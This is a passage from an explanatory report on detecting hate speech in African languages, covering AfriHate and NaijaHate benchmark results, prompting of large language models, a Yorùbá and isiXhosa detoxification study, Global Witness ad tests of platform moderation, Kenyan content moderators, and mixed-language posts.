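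Muhammad and colleagues give higher scores elsewhere in the paper, also labelled macro-F1. The fine-tuned model that scores 59.41 in Yorùbá, for example, scores 74.32 there. The higher scores look like weighted averages, in which each class counts in proportion to its number of test tweets. The Twi test set has 698 tweets, with at least 100 in each of the three classes, so at most 498 are abusive. Weighting the three F1 scores by 498, 100 and 100 gives about 79 for the fine-tuned model and 76 for GPT-4o. The paper's higher scores for Twi are 78.68 and 75.86, while the plain averages of the three classes are 63.66 and 62.64. The same calculation for Yorùbá gives about 74.6, close to the reported 74.32.

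The overall ranking still holds, since the fine-tuned model scores 78.16 and GPT-4o scores 71.71 in the other tables. But those averages hide failures on small classes, which macro-F1 is meant to expose. The paper's text also describes AfriBERTa as the best model on Yorùbá, but AfriTeVa V2 scores higher in the table, with 79.88 against AfriBERTa's 72.37.

### Why the fine-tuned model misses Yorùbá hate

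At least 100 of the 150 hateful Yorùbá tweets went into the test set, which left no more than 50 for training and tuning combined. After training on Yorùbá alone, AfroXLMR-76L had a hate F1 of 6.90, which it could have reached by finding as few as four of the hateful test tweets. Training on all 15 languages raised its F1 only to 11.76. GPT-4o scored 53.01 with 20 examples in its prompt, so most of its ability to detect hate speech must come from data other than those examples.

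Scarcity cannot be the whole explanation. IsiZulu has 147 hateful tweets and the same minimum of 100 in its test set, yet AfroXLMR-76L scored 68.79 on isiZulu hate after training on that language alone, and 79.55 after training on all 15. One possible reason is that isiZulu hate is more uniform. In Muhammad and colleagues' tally of targets, 95% of the isiZulu entries are for ethnicity, compared with 41% of the Yorùbá ones. A model can learn one slur for foreigners from a few dozen tweets much more easily than a mixture of ethnic, political and religious attacks. The tally is only a rough guide, because it lists more targets than there are hateful tweets in both languages. In isiZulu, the ethnicity entries alone outnumber the hateful tweets.

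Training on more social media text may help. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining AfroXLMR on 3.56 million sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages, then fine-tuned it on *AfriHate*. Its average score over the 14 languages they list rose from 65.2 to 69.8. The Yorùbá score rose from 53.44 to 77.9, which accounts for more than a third of the total gain.

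A jump that large probably means that the model started to recognise the hate class. A model that scores about 82 on both abusive and neutral tweets and 0 on hateful ones has a macro-F1 of about 55. Belay and colleagues report five Yorùbá scores for different training recipes. Four lie between 53 and 55, including one for a model trained on the extra social media text and then on emotion data, and the fifth is 77.9. With so few hateful tweets to learn from, a model may learn the class on one run and not on another, so it would take several runs to tell how much of the gain is due to the new text.

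Belay and colleagues also report that their model beats GPT-4o by 68.8 to 63.5, but GPT-4o had no solved examples to work from. With five, it scored 69.3 in *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023), a 15-task benchmark they later extended to newer models.

### What five examples add

Muhammad and colleagues tested the same models with no examples, with five, and with more than five. The scores below are averages over 15 languages and five differently worded prompts. GPT-4o's scores also appear to be weighted by class size, and the open models' scores may be too.

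| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13.08 | 39.35 | 42.10 |
| Aya 23 35B | 19.20 | 46.28 | 48.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.59 | 52.91 | 56.38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 36.96 | 57.39 | 58.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.21 | 55.37 | 57.29 |
| GPT-4o | 62.69 | 68.71 | 71.71 |

Five examples raised the open models' scores by 18 to 31 points, and a further fifteen added less than 4. Five tweets cannot teach a model Oromo or Twi, so much of the open models' poor performance without examples must have had causes other than weak knowledge of the language.

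The low scores were probably due in part to the form of the answers. Picking one of three labels at random would score around 30, and Mistral 7B, Aya 23 and Gemma 2 9B all scored well below that. A model can do worse than guessing if it gives nearly every tweet the same label or replies in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Giving the model examples corrects both problems without improving its understanding of the tweets.

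Some of the models' errors came from confusing hate with abuse. Ojo and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Yorùbá tweet that uses *oloriburuku*, translated here as "brainless", about Igbo people. Without examples, the model labelled the tweet abusive. Given five examples, it labelled the tweet hateful, as the annotators had. It had evidently recognised the insult the first time but had not put insults to a whole people in a separate category. Ojo and colleagues add that even native speakers often need to see examples before they can apply the distinction.

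The boundary of hate speech is harder to find when the target is political. Only one of the five prompts that Muhammad and colleagues used names political affiliation in its definition of hate. The other four list race, religion, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation, followed by "other characteristics". Giving GPT-4o five examples raised its score by 15 points in Tigrinya, 11 in Oromo and 10 in Kinyarwanda, where politics was the main target. In Somali, where politics was also the main target, its score fell by 4 points, so the omission of political affiliation from most of the prompts can be only part of the explanation.

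Ojo and colleagues found that, in African languages, five examples raised GPT-4o's hate speech score by 5.8 points, but raised its topic score by only 0.4 and lowered its sentiment score by 0.3. If the examples mainly helped GPT-4o to read the languages, its scores on those other tasks should have improved as well. But the effect varies by model, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained only 2 points on hate speech.

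Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. Gemma 2 27B averaged 37.0 across Muhammad and colleagues' five prompts without examples, while Ojo and colleagues report 45.5 for its best prompt. Choosing the best prompt by its test score overstates how well a model would do on new tweets, because a user would not know in advance which prompt works best.

*AfriHate* has no English tweets, so these results don't show how much worse the models are at judging hate in African languages than in English. Nigerian Pidgin is the closest of the 15 languages to English, yet GPT-4o scored 63.5 on it, below its average of 68.0 and its 83.3 on Swahili. The fine-tuned model also did badly on Pidgin, which suggests that the Pidgin tweets or their labels are hard to classify regardless of a model's training.

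All the prompted models in the table are from 2023 and 2024. Ojo and colleagues later tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4, but only on AfroBench-Lite, a smaller test with no hate speech task. The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better than GPT-4o did, but we would have to interpret their scores with caution, because the tweets and labels have been public since 2025 and may have been in their training data. Ojo and colleagues warn that companies disclose too little about their training data for outsiders to check.

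### Rewriting insults in isiXhosa and Yorùbá

A moderation tool can also suggest a politer version of a post, a task called detoxification. Agbeyangi (2026), in *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá*, built a small detoxification system that runs on an ordinary laptop. Native speakers checked the data, which consist of 178 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences in each language.

The system first decides whether a sentence is toxic. It strips every mark from the letters, including the dots under Yorùbá vowels, so that marked and unmarked spellings of a word match. It then gives each word or pair of words a weight:

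weight = count in the sentence × log(number of sentences ÷ number of sentences containing the word)

A word that occurs in few sentences gets a high weight, and one that occurs everywhere gets almost none. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learns which words indicate toxicity and combines their weights into a probability that the sentence is toxic.

Agbeyangi split the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The average accuracy was 83% for Yorùbá and 63% for isiXhosa. Guessing would be about 50% accurate because the data are balanced. On two of the five isiXhosa parts, accuracy was only 54% and 56%, below the range of 61% to 72% given in the paper's abstract.

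The most influential words help to explain the difference. In Yorùbá they include *asiwere*, an insult meaning "mad person". In isiXhosa, *kwakho* counted towards toxicity and *yakho* counted against it, although both are forms of "your". IsiXhosa, like isiZulu, combines what would be several English words into one, so the same root appears in many forms. The 178 pairs are too few to show which forms matter, so the model probably learned chance patterns in the sample.

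When the system judges a sentence toxic, it looks for that sentence in its collection of pairs and returns the neutral partner. If there is no match, it replaces words from a list of offensive terms. Agbeyangi reports that the system rewrote every toxic sentence it detected and left all the neutral ones unchanged. The result for toxic sentences means little where the sentences were already in the collection. The result for neutral sentences can apply only to those the detector classified correctly, because on three of the isiXhosa parts it labelled 12 to 16 neutral sentences as toxic.

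The rewritten sentences do not always keep the original meaning either. The Yorùbá for "there is no hope for you" becomes "there is hope for you if you work hard". An isiXhosa threat, "I will hurt you", becomes a complaint that the speaker feels hurt by the other person's words or deeds. A platform that automatically substituted these kinder sentences would misrepresent what its users meant.

Agbeyangi tested no large language model and did not compare marked with unmarked text, so the study does not show how well a chatbot would do at this task or whether removing the marks helped. Its accuracy figures come from short, deliberately written sentences split equally between two classes, so they are not comparable with *AfriHate* scores.

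### What tweets found by keyword cannot show

A keyword search finds only the kinds of hate its keywords cover. If a hateful tweet relies on an unlisted nickname or a proverb, it probably never entered the dataset, so a model that would miss it doesn't score any lower. Similarly, a search for *wèrè* would not find *wayrey* unless someone had listed both, so *AfriHate* may contain less of the respelled and mixed text that models find hardest. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias and note that no dataset covers every form of hate.

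The proportion of hateful tweets in a benchmark also affects how useful a model looks. Suppose a model finds 80% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 1,000 tweets with the same share of hate as the Amharic set, 453 are hateful. The model flags 362 of those and 27 others, so 93% of its flags are right. If only one post in 1,000 is hateful, the same model flags 800 hateful posts and 49,950 others in every million, so fewer than 2% of its flags are right. Moderators checking those flags would spend nearly all their time on harmless posts.

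Muhammad and colleagues therefore advise against using models trained on *AfriHate* to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to review flagged posts. To estimate how many false alarms those reviewers would face, researchers need posts that were not selected for containing offensive words. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) describes such a test of GPT-5.1 and older hate speech detectors, using representative samples of posts.

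## Hate speech detection on real platforms

Reliably labelling a random sample of posts takes a lot of annotators' time, because almost all of the posts are harmless. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) did this for Nigerian Twitter in *NAIJAHATE*.

### A random sample of Nigerian tweets

Tonneau and colleagues started from 2.2 billion tweets, posted between 2007 and 2023 by 2.8 million users who gave a location in Nigeria. Four Nigerians (a Hausa man, a Hausa-Fulani woman, an Igbo man and a Yorùbá woman) labelled 35,976 of these tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral, with three people judging each tweet. "Offensive" means roughly what *AfriHate* calls abusive. "Hateful" is narrower than in *AfriHate*, because Tonneau and colleagues' guidelines do not list political affiliation as a protected characteristic.

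The labelled tweets come from four samples, and the share of hate differs enormously between them.

| Sample | How the tweets were chosen | Tweets | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Lists of 89 slurs and 45 words for groups that are often targets | 1,607 | 33% |
| Active learning | A model's suggestions, in 25 rounds | 2,405 | 25% |
| Top-scored | The tweets that the tested models ranked as most hateful | 1,965 | 50% |
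| Random | Chance | 29,999 | 0.16% (49 tweets) |

Active learning lets a model help find its own training examples. Tonneau and colleagues trained a model on the keyword sample, ran it over 100 million tweets, and had annotators label 100 of the tweets it scored highly. They added these to the training data and repeated the process. Of the hateful tweets in the active learning sample, 72.5% contained none of the listed keywords, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

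In the random sample the figure was 93.8%, or 46 of the 49 hateful tweets. Other keyword lists would catch more or fewer of them, but most of the hate that Nigerians post evidently looks different from what a keyword search returns. The selection bias that *AfriHate* acknowledges may therefore be large.

### What average precision measures

A detector gives each tweet a score, and moderators can work down the list from the highest score. Average precision measures how close to the top the hateful tweets are, without requiring anyone to choose a cut-off:

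1. Sort the tweets from the highest score to the lowest.
2. At each hateful tweet, calculate the precision so far, which is the share of tweets down to that point that are hateful.
3. Average these values over all the hateful tweets.

Suppose a model ranks 1,000 tweets, and the four hateful ones come 1st, 2nd, 10th and 40th. The precision at those points is 1/1, 2/2, 3/10 and 4/40, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.6, or 60%.

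A model that ranked a large sample of tweets at random would score roughly the base rate, the share of hateful tweets in the sample, because that share would be about the same at every point in the list. The base rate is 50% on the top-scored sample, 0.16% on the random sample, and about 28% on the keyword and active learning samples combined. One of the tested models, mDeBERTaV3, learned nothing useful from its training and scored very close to chance on these three sets, with 49.6%, 0.2% and 29.2%.

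### From selected tweets to random ones

Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned a dozen models on 90% of the keyword and active learning tweets and tested them on the other 10%, repeating this with ten different splits. GPT-3.5 and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity-scoring service from Google, got no training on Nigerian tweets. The table gives average precision in percent.

| Model | Earlier training text | Held-out tweets | Top-scored tweets | Random tweets |
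|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | | about 28 | 50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | Many sources | | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| Perspective API | Not public | | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| XLM-R | General text in many languages | 76.7 | 83.6 | 22.1 |
| AfroXLM-R | African languages | 79.7 | 86.1 | 24.7 |
| XLM-T | Tweets in many languages | 79.0 | 84.5 | 22.5 |
| NaijaXLM-T (198M) | 198 million Nigerian tweets | 83.0 | 90.2 | 33.1 |
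| NaijaXLM-T (full) | 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets | 83.4 | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| BERTweet | English tweets | 83.6 | 88.5 | 34.0 |

The best models score between 83% and 90% on the selected tweets and about 34% on the random ones. Much of the drop occurs because hate is rare in the random sample, so most of the tweets a detector flags are harmless. The random sample is also harder because so few of its hateful tweets contain an obvious slur. Its harmless tweets are probably easier to recognise, though, because harmless tweets in the selected samples often mention the groups under attack.

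The models rank in nearly the same order on each test set, so a benchmark of selected tweets is still useful for choosing between them, but it poorly predicts how many errors the chosen model will make.

A score of 34% is about 200 times chance level, so the best models rank hateful tweets far above most others. But none of them is accurate enough to delete posts by itself. For the full NaijaXLM-T, no cut-off gives precision and recall both above 50%, and the model's highest possible F1 is 39.5.

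The two systems without Nigerian training data did much worse, though GPT-3.5's score of 3.1% may understate its ability. Tonneau and colleagues asked it five times whether each tweet was neutral, offensive or hateful, without defining the terms, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the tweet's score. This allows only six different scores for 30,000 tweets, so many must have tied, and average precision suffers when a model cannot rank the tweets it flags. They tried only one prompt, without the solved examples that helped GPT-4o on *AfriHate*, and used a June 2023 version of the model, so these figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

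### The same model trained on different tweets

XLM-T and one version of NaijaXLM-T allow a controlled comparison because both were made by training XLM-R further on 198 million tweets. They have the same architecture, and their tweets were cleaned in the same way and used once. XLM-T's tweets came from many countries, while NaijaXLM-T's came only from Nigeria. After identical fine-tuning, average precision on random tweets was 22.5% for XLM-T and 33.1% for NaijaXLM-T, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

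XLM-R scored 22.1% with no training on extra tweets. Training it on tweets from around the world added almost nothing, while training it on the same number of Nigerian tweets added 11 points. Using eleven times as many Nigerian tweets added less than one further point.

The test tweets came from the same collection of 2.2 billion tweets, so the full NaijaXLM-T was presumably pretrained on them, though without their labels. This overlap cannot explain much of its advantage, because the smaller version was pretrained on only about one in eleven of the test tweets and scored nearly as well.

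The comparison shows that local text matters, but not which features of it, since Nigerian tweets differ from others in their English, slang, subjects and the people they mention. However, BERTweet, which was trained from scratch on English tweets with a vocabulary made for tweets, did as well as the Nigerian models. Tonneau and colleagues point out that most Nigerian tweets are in English and that BERTweet's training data may include some of them. The models built for African languages did less well. AfroXLM-R scored 24.7%, and AfriBERTa, which *AfriHate* also tested, scored 12.5%.

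The choice of labelled tweets for fine-tuning made an even larger difference. Tonneau and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-T on three older datasets as well as their own:

- HateXplain, which contains American English posts, gave 84.2% on its own held-out posts and 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. Among the errors was a Hausa greeting that the model took for an American slur.
- HSCodeMix, with Nigerian tweets from a protest movement and the 2023 presidential election, gave 1.9%.
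- HERDPhobia, with Nigerian tweets about Fulani herdsmen, gave 3.3%. A model that has seen only one target misses other kinds of hate, such as misogyny.

Their own labelled tweets gave 22.5%. Most of the variety in those tweets came from active learning. When they matched keyword and active learning tweets in number and share of hate, the active learning tweets gave better results on random tweets for all the models they compared.

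### What human review would take

Since no model could safely delete tweets automatically, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much work it would take for people to check the tweets a model flags. Recall is here the share of hateful tweets that reach a reviewer:

share of tweets to review = recall × base rate ÷ precision

On the random tweets, reviewing the top 1% of the model's ranking would catch 60% of the hateful ones. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the precision:

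precision = 0.60 × 0.0016 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 0.10

Nigerian users posted about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023. At a base rate of 0.16%, about 1,470 of those were hateful. Reviewers would read 9,200 tweets a day and find about 880 hateful ones, roughly one in ten of those they read. The other 590 hateful tweets would stay online unreviewed.

To raise the share of hateful tweets they catch to 76%, reviewers would have to read 10% of all tweets, or 92,000 a day. The additional 82,800 tweets would contain only about 240 hateful ones, or roughly one in 350.

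Tonneau and colleagues consider 9,200 tweets a day feasible for a small team to review. For *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed content moderators in Kenya who reviewed hundreds of posts a day, one of whom had a daily target of a thousand. On paper, about nine people with that target could do the work. But the moderators said such targets made them decide after looking at only part of a post. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see.

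### How far 49 tweets can go

All the results on random tweets depend on 49 hateful examples. A recall of 60% means finding about 29 of them, and with ordinary sampling error the true recall could be between about 46% and 74%. The base rate is also uncertain, since 49 in 30,000 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.12% to 0.22%, or 1,100 to 2,000 hateful tweets a day. Twitter may also have deleted some hateful tweets before Tonneau and colleagues collected the data, which would make the real rate higher.

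The larger limitation for African languages is that most of the tweets are in English. Of 500 tweets from the random sample that annotators labeled by language, 77% were in English, 7.3% in Nigerian Pidgin, 1.2% in Hausa and 1% in Yorùbá, and most of the rest contained only links or emojis. At those rates, the sample of 30,000 has about 300 Yorùbá tweets, and if hate is equally common in every language, the expected number of hateful tweets among them is 0.5. The study therefore cannot show how well any model detects hate in Yorùbá or Hausa.

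Systems trained to detect hate speech on American posts failed almost completely on posts in Nigerian English and some Pidgin, even though they could recognize nearly every word. Detecting hate speech requires knowledge of the local targets and insults as well as the language.

### Hate speech submitted as advertisements

Outsiders cannot run a company's detection system on a random sample of posts, so the campaign group Global Witness tested it with advertisements. It submitted ads containing hate speech with a future publication date, waited for the platform's decision, and deleted them before anyone saw them.

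For its report *‘Now is the time to kill’*, Global Witness submitted 12 real Facebook posts to Facebook in 2022, during the war in Ethiopia. Some called for killings, and others compared people to animals. Equal numbers attacked the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayan peoples, but all were in Amharic. Facebook approved all 12. Global Witness told Facebook's owner, Meta, which agreed that it should have rejected them. A week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved those as well.

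Later tests used the same method in Kenya and South Africa. In South Africa, Global Witness' *We need to kill them* covered hatred of migrants, and another test in late 2023 covered threats and insults against women journalists.

| Test | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2022 | Amharic | Facebook approved 14 of 14 |
| Kenya, 2022, before the election | Swahili and English | Facebook approved 22 of 22, some of the English ones only after edits |
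| South Africa, 2023, migrants | English, Afrikaans, isiXhosa, isiZulu | Facebook approved 36 of 38; TikTok and YouTube approved all 38 |
| South Africa, 2023, women journalists | The same four | Facebook and TikTok approved 40 of 40; YouTube approved all 40 but restricted 21; X approved all but two, both in English |

These results rule out a good detection system for ads in these languages. Even a system that caught one in five such ads would approve all 14 only about 4% of the time, if we treat the ads as independent trials. The ads also used plain wording with no coded phrases, so real hate speech would often be harder to detect.

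The tests are weaker evidence on whether Facebook treats African languages worse than English, because it approved nearly all the English ads too. There are only hints of a difference. According to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*, Facebook stopped three English ads in Kenya for bad grammar and swearing, then approved them once Global Witness had corrected the grammar and removed the swear words. It approved the Swahili ads straight away. In South Africa, it rejected one ad about migrants in English and Afrikaans but approved it in isiXhosa and isiZulu, though one ad is too little evidence for a conclusion.

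The country may matter more than the language. Global Witness' *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023) compares these results with similar tests elsewhere. In Norway, Facebook approved all 12 ads, nine of them in Norwegian. In the United States, it rejected some ads in both English and Spanish. Global Witness concludes that Meta puts more effort into moderation in the United States. But the American ads contained election disinformation and death threats against election workers rather than ethnic hatred, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the subject. Facebook also approved 90% of the English death threats, compared with 60% of the Spanish ones.

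It is harder to tell which part of the system failed. The Ethiopian ads were images of text on a plain background, so software would have had to read the Ge'ez characters before it could judge the words. A human reviewer may also have approved some of the ads. TikTok told Global Witness that this happened in late 2023, when a human moderator wrongly overruled software that had correctly flagged the ads about women journalists. If so, a better language model would not have changed the outcome.

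Global Witness argues that hateful posts are even more likely to get through than ads, because Meta claims to hold ads to a stricter standard. Global Witness's evidence from Ethiopia is more mixed. People had reported all 12 original posts to Facebook, and seven were no longer online by the time of the test. Reporting had apparently worked in those cases, though it only works after someone has seen the post.

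### What the companies replied

Meta did not dispute the results in Ethiopia, Kenya or South Africa. It said that the ads broke its rules, that "both machines and people make mistakes", and that it can review ads again after they go live. For Ethiopia, it said it had added staff with local expertise and invested in detecting hate in widely spoken languages, including Amharic. For Kenya, it mentioned teams of Swahili speakers and software that looks for harmful content before anyone reports it. After the Kenyan test, Meta published a statement about its election preparations. Global Witness then submitted two more ads, one in each language, and Facebook approved both.

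Meta objected that the samples in the American tests were small and unrepresentative. Global Witness accepts that they were small, but answers that it has submitted more than 100 ads in total, that such extreme wording should be easy to catch, and that outsiders cannot test many more ads because Meta does not let them open a large number of accounts. Meta had already banned the accounts that submitted the test ads. The objection is stronger against a specific percentage than against a series of tests in which almost every ad was approved.

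Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission, a public body, said its own investigations agreed with the Kenyan findings, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. It is unclear from that summary how the commission investigated.

### Kenyan moderators and Tanzanian posts

Both people and software misread posts. Elswah's study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, examined how platforms moderate Swahili in Kenya and Tanzania. The research, carried out in 2024, combined an online survey of 143 frequent social media users with 23 interviews with moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates. Elswah found that platforms organise moderation in three ways.

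Meta applied the same rules everywhere, and its Swahili moderators in Nairobi also had to judge English posts from countries such as Norway and the United States. TikTok adjusted some rules to local law and custom. Its moderators had to mark videos of khat, a leaf chewed as a stimulant, as drug content if the videos came from Tanzania, but not if they came from Kenya, where khat is a legal crop. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, hired moderators from each country to judge posts from that country.

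The contractors for Meta and TikTok hired almost only Kenyans to moderate Swahili posts, though Tanzania has more Swahili speakers. Some words differ in meaning between the two countries. *Shoga*, for example, can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. One former moderator described having to guess at Tanzanian posts and asking for help from a quality analyst who was also Kenyan. A wrong decision counted against the moderator's performance score.

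These errors may also end up in the software. If a company trains a detector on its moderators' decisions, the detector will learn a Kenyan reading of Tanzanian Swahili. Elswah does not report whether companies do this. Researchers at a roundtable she held said they had ChatGPT label some of their Swahili data because human annotators were too expensive. A detector trained on those labels will copy ChatGPT's mistakes, and testing it on the same kind of labels will not reveal them.

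JamiiForums uses software only to remove spam and insults and to hide posts that many users have reported. A moderator then decides what to do with the reported posts. Many of the people Elswah interviewed praised the results. But the site has about three million users a day, and Elswah questions whether much larger platforms could afford the same approach.

Of the 107 survey participants who had reported a post to a platform, about 46% said the platform had acted on it. This figure cannot be used to estimate how often platforms miss hate speech in Swahili, because the participants were not a random sample and some of the reported posts may not have broken any rule. The interviews are more useful for understanding how moderation works than for estimating how often it fails.

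### The lawsuit over Facebook and Tigray

A petition against Meta is before a court in Kenya. Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, both Ethiopian, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, filed it in December 2022. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, from 2020 to 2022. According to allAfrica's *Kenya*, they want a $2.4 billion fund for victims.

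*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, an opinion article by Gathimba (2026), describes the events behind the case. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified Meareg's father, the chemistry professor Meareg Amare, as Tigrayan and accused him of links with the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the Ethiopian government. Users called him a "snake". On 3 November, a group of men followed him home from his university and shot him dead. Tekle, who works for Amnesty International, says that false accusations on Facebook have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia.

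Meta's defence so far has been that the case does not belong in Kenya, because the company is not registered there and Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to be heard in the United States. The High Court rejected this in April 2025, when Justice Lawrence Mugambi held that Kenyan courts can hear claims over the work of moderators based in Kenya, as Capital FM's *Kenya’s High Court affirms jurisdiction over Meta violations in Ethiopia* (2025) reported. The petitioners have since asked to add new evidence, which Meta opposes, and the court scheduled a hearing on that question for 12 November 2026. The April 2025 ruling settled only that the case can go ahead, so the claims about amplification remain allegations.

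Even if the petitioners win, the case may reveal little about how well software understands Amharic. Their main complaint is that Facebook's recommendation system spread the posts, which it could have done whether or not a detector recognised them as hateful. Gathimba also describes what would be failures of policy and staffing, writing that Facebook preferred milder measures to deleting posts because it wanted to protect its engagement figures, and that Ethiopian organisations in its "trusted partner" programme complained of slow or dismissive responses to their reports.

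The posts about Meareg Amare show why hate speech can be hard to detect. A message that gives someone's ethnicity and accuses them of helping an enemy may contain no insult. Some users complained that the posts would only warn him, and urged others to act quickly. A reader who didn't know about the war might see nothing hateful in those comments.

### What is known about language coverage

Companies say more about which languages their staff speak than about how well they detect hate speech in those languages. TikTok told Global Witness in 2023 that its moderators speak more than 70 languages and dialects, including isiZulu, isiXhosa, Afrikaans and Sesotho. It had approved every test ad in three of those languages, so employing speakers of a language is not enough to catch hate speech in it.

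Most changes that companies have announced since then concern policy. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its fact-checkers in the United States and remove less content. The announcement was not about African languages, but a company that removes less may also tolerate more missed hate speech elsewhere. In July 2026, the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reported that most platforms had scaled back moderation while anti-immigrant content was spreading in South Africa. A monitor it interviewed said that YouTube and TikTok had removed some of the content, and was disappointed by X and Meta's response. This is one observer's account of one episode, and it does not include a count of the posts that stayed up.

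Removal figures alone do not show how well a platform detects hate speech. After the 2022 Kenyan election, Meta's Nick Clegg wrote that the ad test had helped the company improve its AI systems and that Meta had taken down thousands of pieces of hate speech. Foxglove, a legal campaign group that worked on the test, objects in *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* (2022) that Meta will not say how much hate speech there was in total. That total is needed to calculate recall, the share of hate speech that was caught.

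Meta could estimate how much hate speech its systems miss in each language by having people label a random sample of posts, as Tonneau and colleagues did. At the rate they found on Nigerian Twitter, 30,000 Swahili posts would include about 50 hateful ones, enough for a rough estimate.

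## Mixed-language posts, idioms and words with local meanings

A random sample of Kenyan posts would contain very little text purely in Swahili. *PolitiKweli*, a collection of tweets about Kenya's 2022 general election, has 8,104 texts in English, 2,472 that mix Swahili with English, and only 33 in Swahili alone, according to Amol, who presented it. Election tweets probably contain more English than messages between friends do, but mixed texts still outnumbered purely Swahili ones by about 75 to 1.

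### Why people mix languages online

Ombui, Muchemi and Wagacha (2021) explain in *Psychosocial Features for Hate Speech Detection in Code-switched Texts* that nearly all Kenyans speak a mother tongue, such as Gikuyu or Luo, along with Swahili, English or both. Many also use Sheng, an urban slang. People switch languages to stress a point and to show which group they belong to. Showing group membership this way matters for hate speech because it can separate "our" people from the people under attack. Ombui and colleagues also think some writers mix languages to disguise hatred, but they base this on reading the tweets they studied and give no count.

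Tonneau and colleagues found that about 1% of tweets on Nigerian Twitter mix English with Pidgin. An offensive tweet can also be in English except for the insult, as in one of their examples, "Stop spewing rubbish, mumu", where *mumu* means "fool".

### How a mixed post gets past a classifier

One of Ombui and colleagues' Kenyan tweets begins in English with a promise to swear in the opposition leader Raila Odinga as president. It then switches to Swahili for one sentence, *Nyinyi Gikuyu mtabaki na uyo mwizi wenu* ("You Kikuyus will be left with your thief"), and ends in English with a boast about Odinga's votes.

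Most of the words are English, so a language identifier that gives each post one label would probably choose English, and the tweet would not reach a Swahili classifier. An English-centric tokenizer probably keeps "president" whole and cuts *mtabaki* ("you will remain") into pieces. A classifier trained only on English can use only the two ordinary campaign sentences, because the insult and the group it targets are both in Swahili.

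Researchers have often made this problem worse by discarding mixed posts. Ombui and colleagues report that earlier hate speech studies treated them as noise and dropped them. Muhammad and colleagues kept many mixed tweets in *AfriHate*, but removed those that annotators judged to be in a language other than the intended one. They also had to train their own language identifier, because existing ones did badly on African social media posts. Some new datasets still exclude mixed posts by design. *Kiswahili Hate speech dataset* (Lisalitsa, 2026) contains 6,451 posts, mainly from Kenya, all in Swahili. A model trained on them might learn to recognise the Swahili sentence above, but its training data would include no posts that switch languages around such a sentence.

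### Mixed hate speech in Kenya's 2017 election

Ombui and colleagues built one of the first hate speech collections that kept mixed-language posts. For their companion paper, *Building and Annotating a Codeswitched Hate Speech Corpora* (2021), they gathered about 400,000 tweets, mostly from the 2017 presidential campaign. They searched for insults, hostile hashtags, phrases such as "All Kikuyus are" and the accounts of politicians known for inflammatory posts. About 29,000 of the tweets mixed languages.

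Twenty-seven students and staff at a Nairobi university labelled about 50,000 of the tweets, with three people judging each one. They marked 6% as hate speech, 19% as offensive and 75% as neither. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on the same scale as kappa, was only 0.52. Ombui and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to annotators who missed some of the training.

One study handled mixed-language posts by sorting words into families by their role in hate speech, whatever their language. One family covers words that separate "us" from "them", so English "they" and Swahili *hawa* ("these") count as the same signal. A second covers anger, threats and insults, and a third covers words that degrade people, such as names of insects. The families can also include coded words. *Madoadoa* means "spots" in Swahili, but some politicians used it for people from other regions during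 the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, so a correct English translation would lose the threat.

The best of nine classifiers found 85% of hateful messages, and 81% of the messages it flagged were hateful, for an F1 of 83. The test had only 635 messages, about a third of them hateful, a far higher share than in the full collection. The classifier wrongly flagged 14% of offensive messages and 4% of neutral ones as hateful. At those rates, in 1,000 tweets with the same mix of classes as the 50,000, it would flag about 52 hateful, 26 offensive and 30 neutral tweets, so just under half of its flags would be right. Ombui and colleagues report no separate score for mixed-language messages, so the test does not show whether the word families solved the problem they were designed for.

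They also ask whether the coded terms of one campaign survive until the next, but their data is not enough to tell. If the terms change, a classifier built for 2017 would need new word lists for each later election.

Later work has reused and extended this data. Muhammad and colleagues relabelled some of an earlier Swahili collection by Ombui's group for *AfriHate*. Oirere and Ndung'u (2024) compared newer types of language model on mixed English and Swahili hate speech. *State of NLP in Kenya* (2024) describes a collection of over 29,000 mixed-language tweets about ride-hailing companies, in English, Swahili and Sheng, but only about 2,500 are labelled, for sentiment and emotion.

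*EkoHate* (Ilevbare et al.) gives the clearest sign that training on mixed-language posts can work. It collected mixed-language tweets aimed at three candidates for governor of Lagos, Nigeria. The best F1 was 95.1 for separating normal tweets from offensive ones, but 70.3 with four finer labels. The tweets all concern one political contest, so a classifier might do worse on other subjects.

### English, Amharic and the two together

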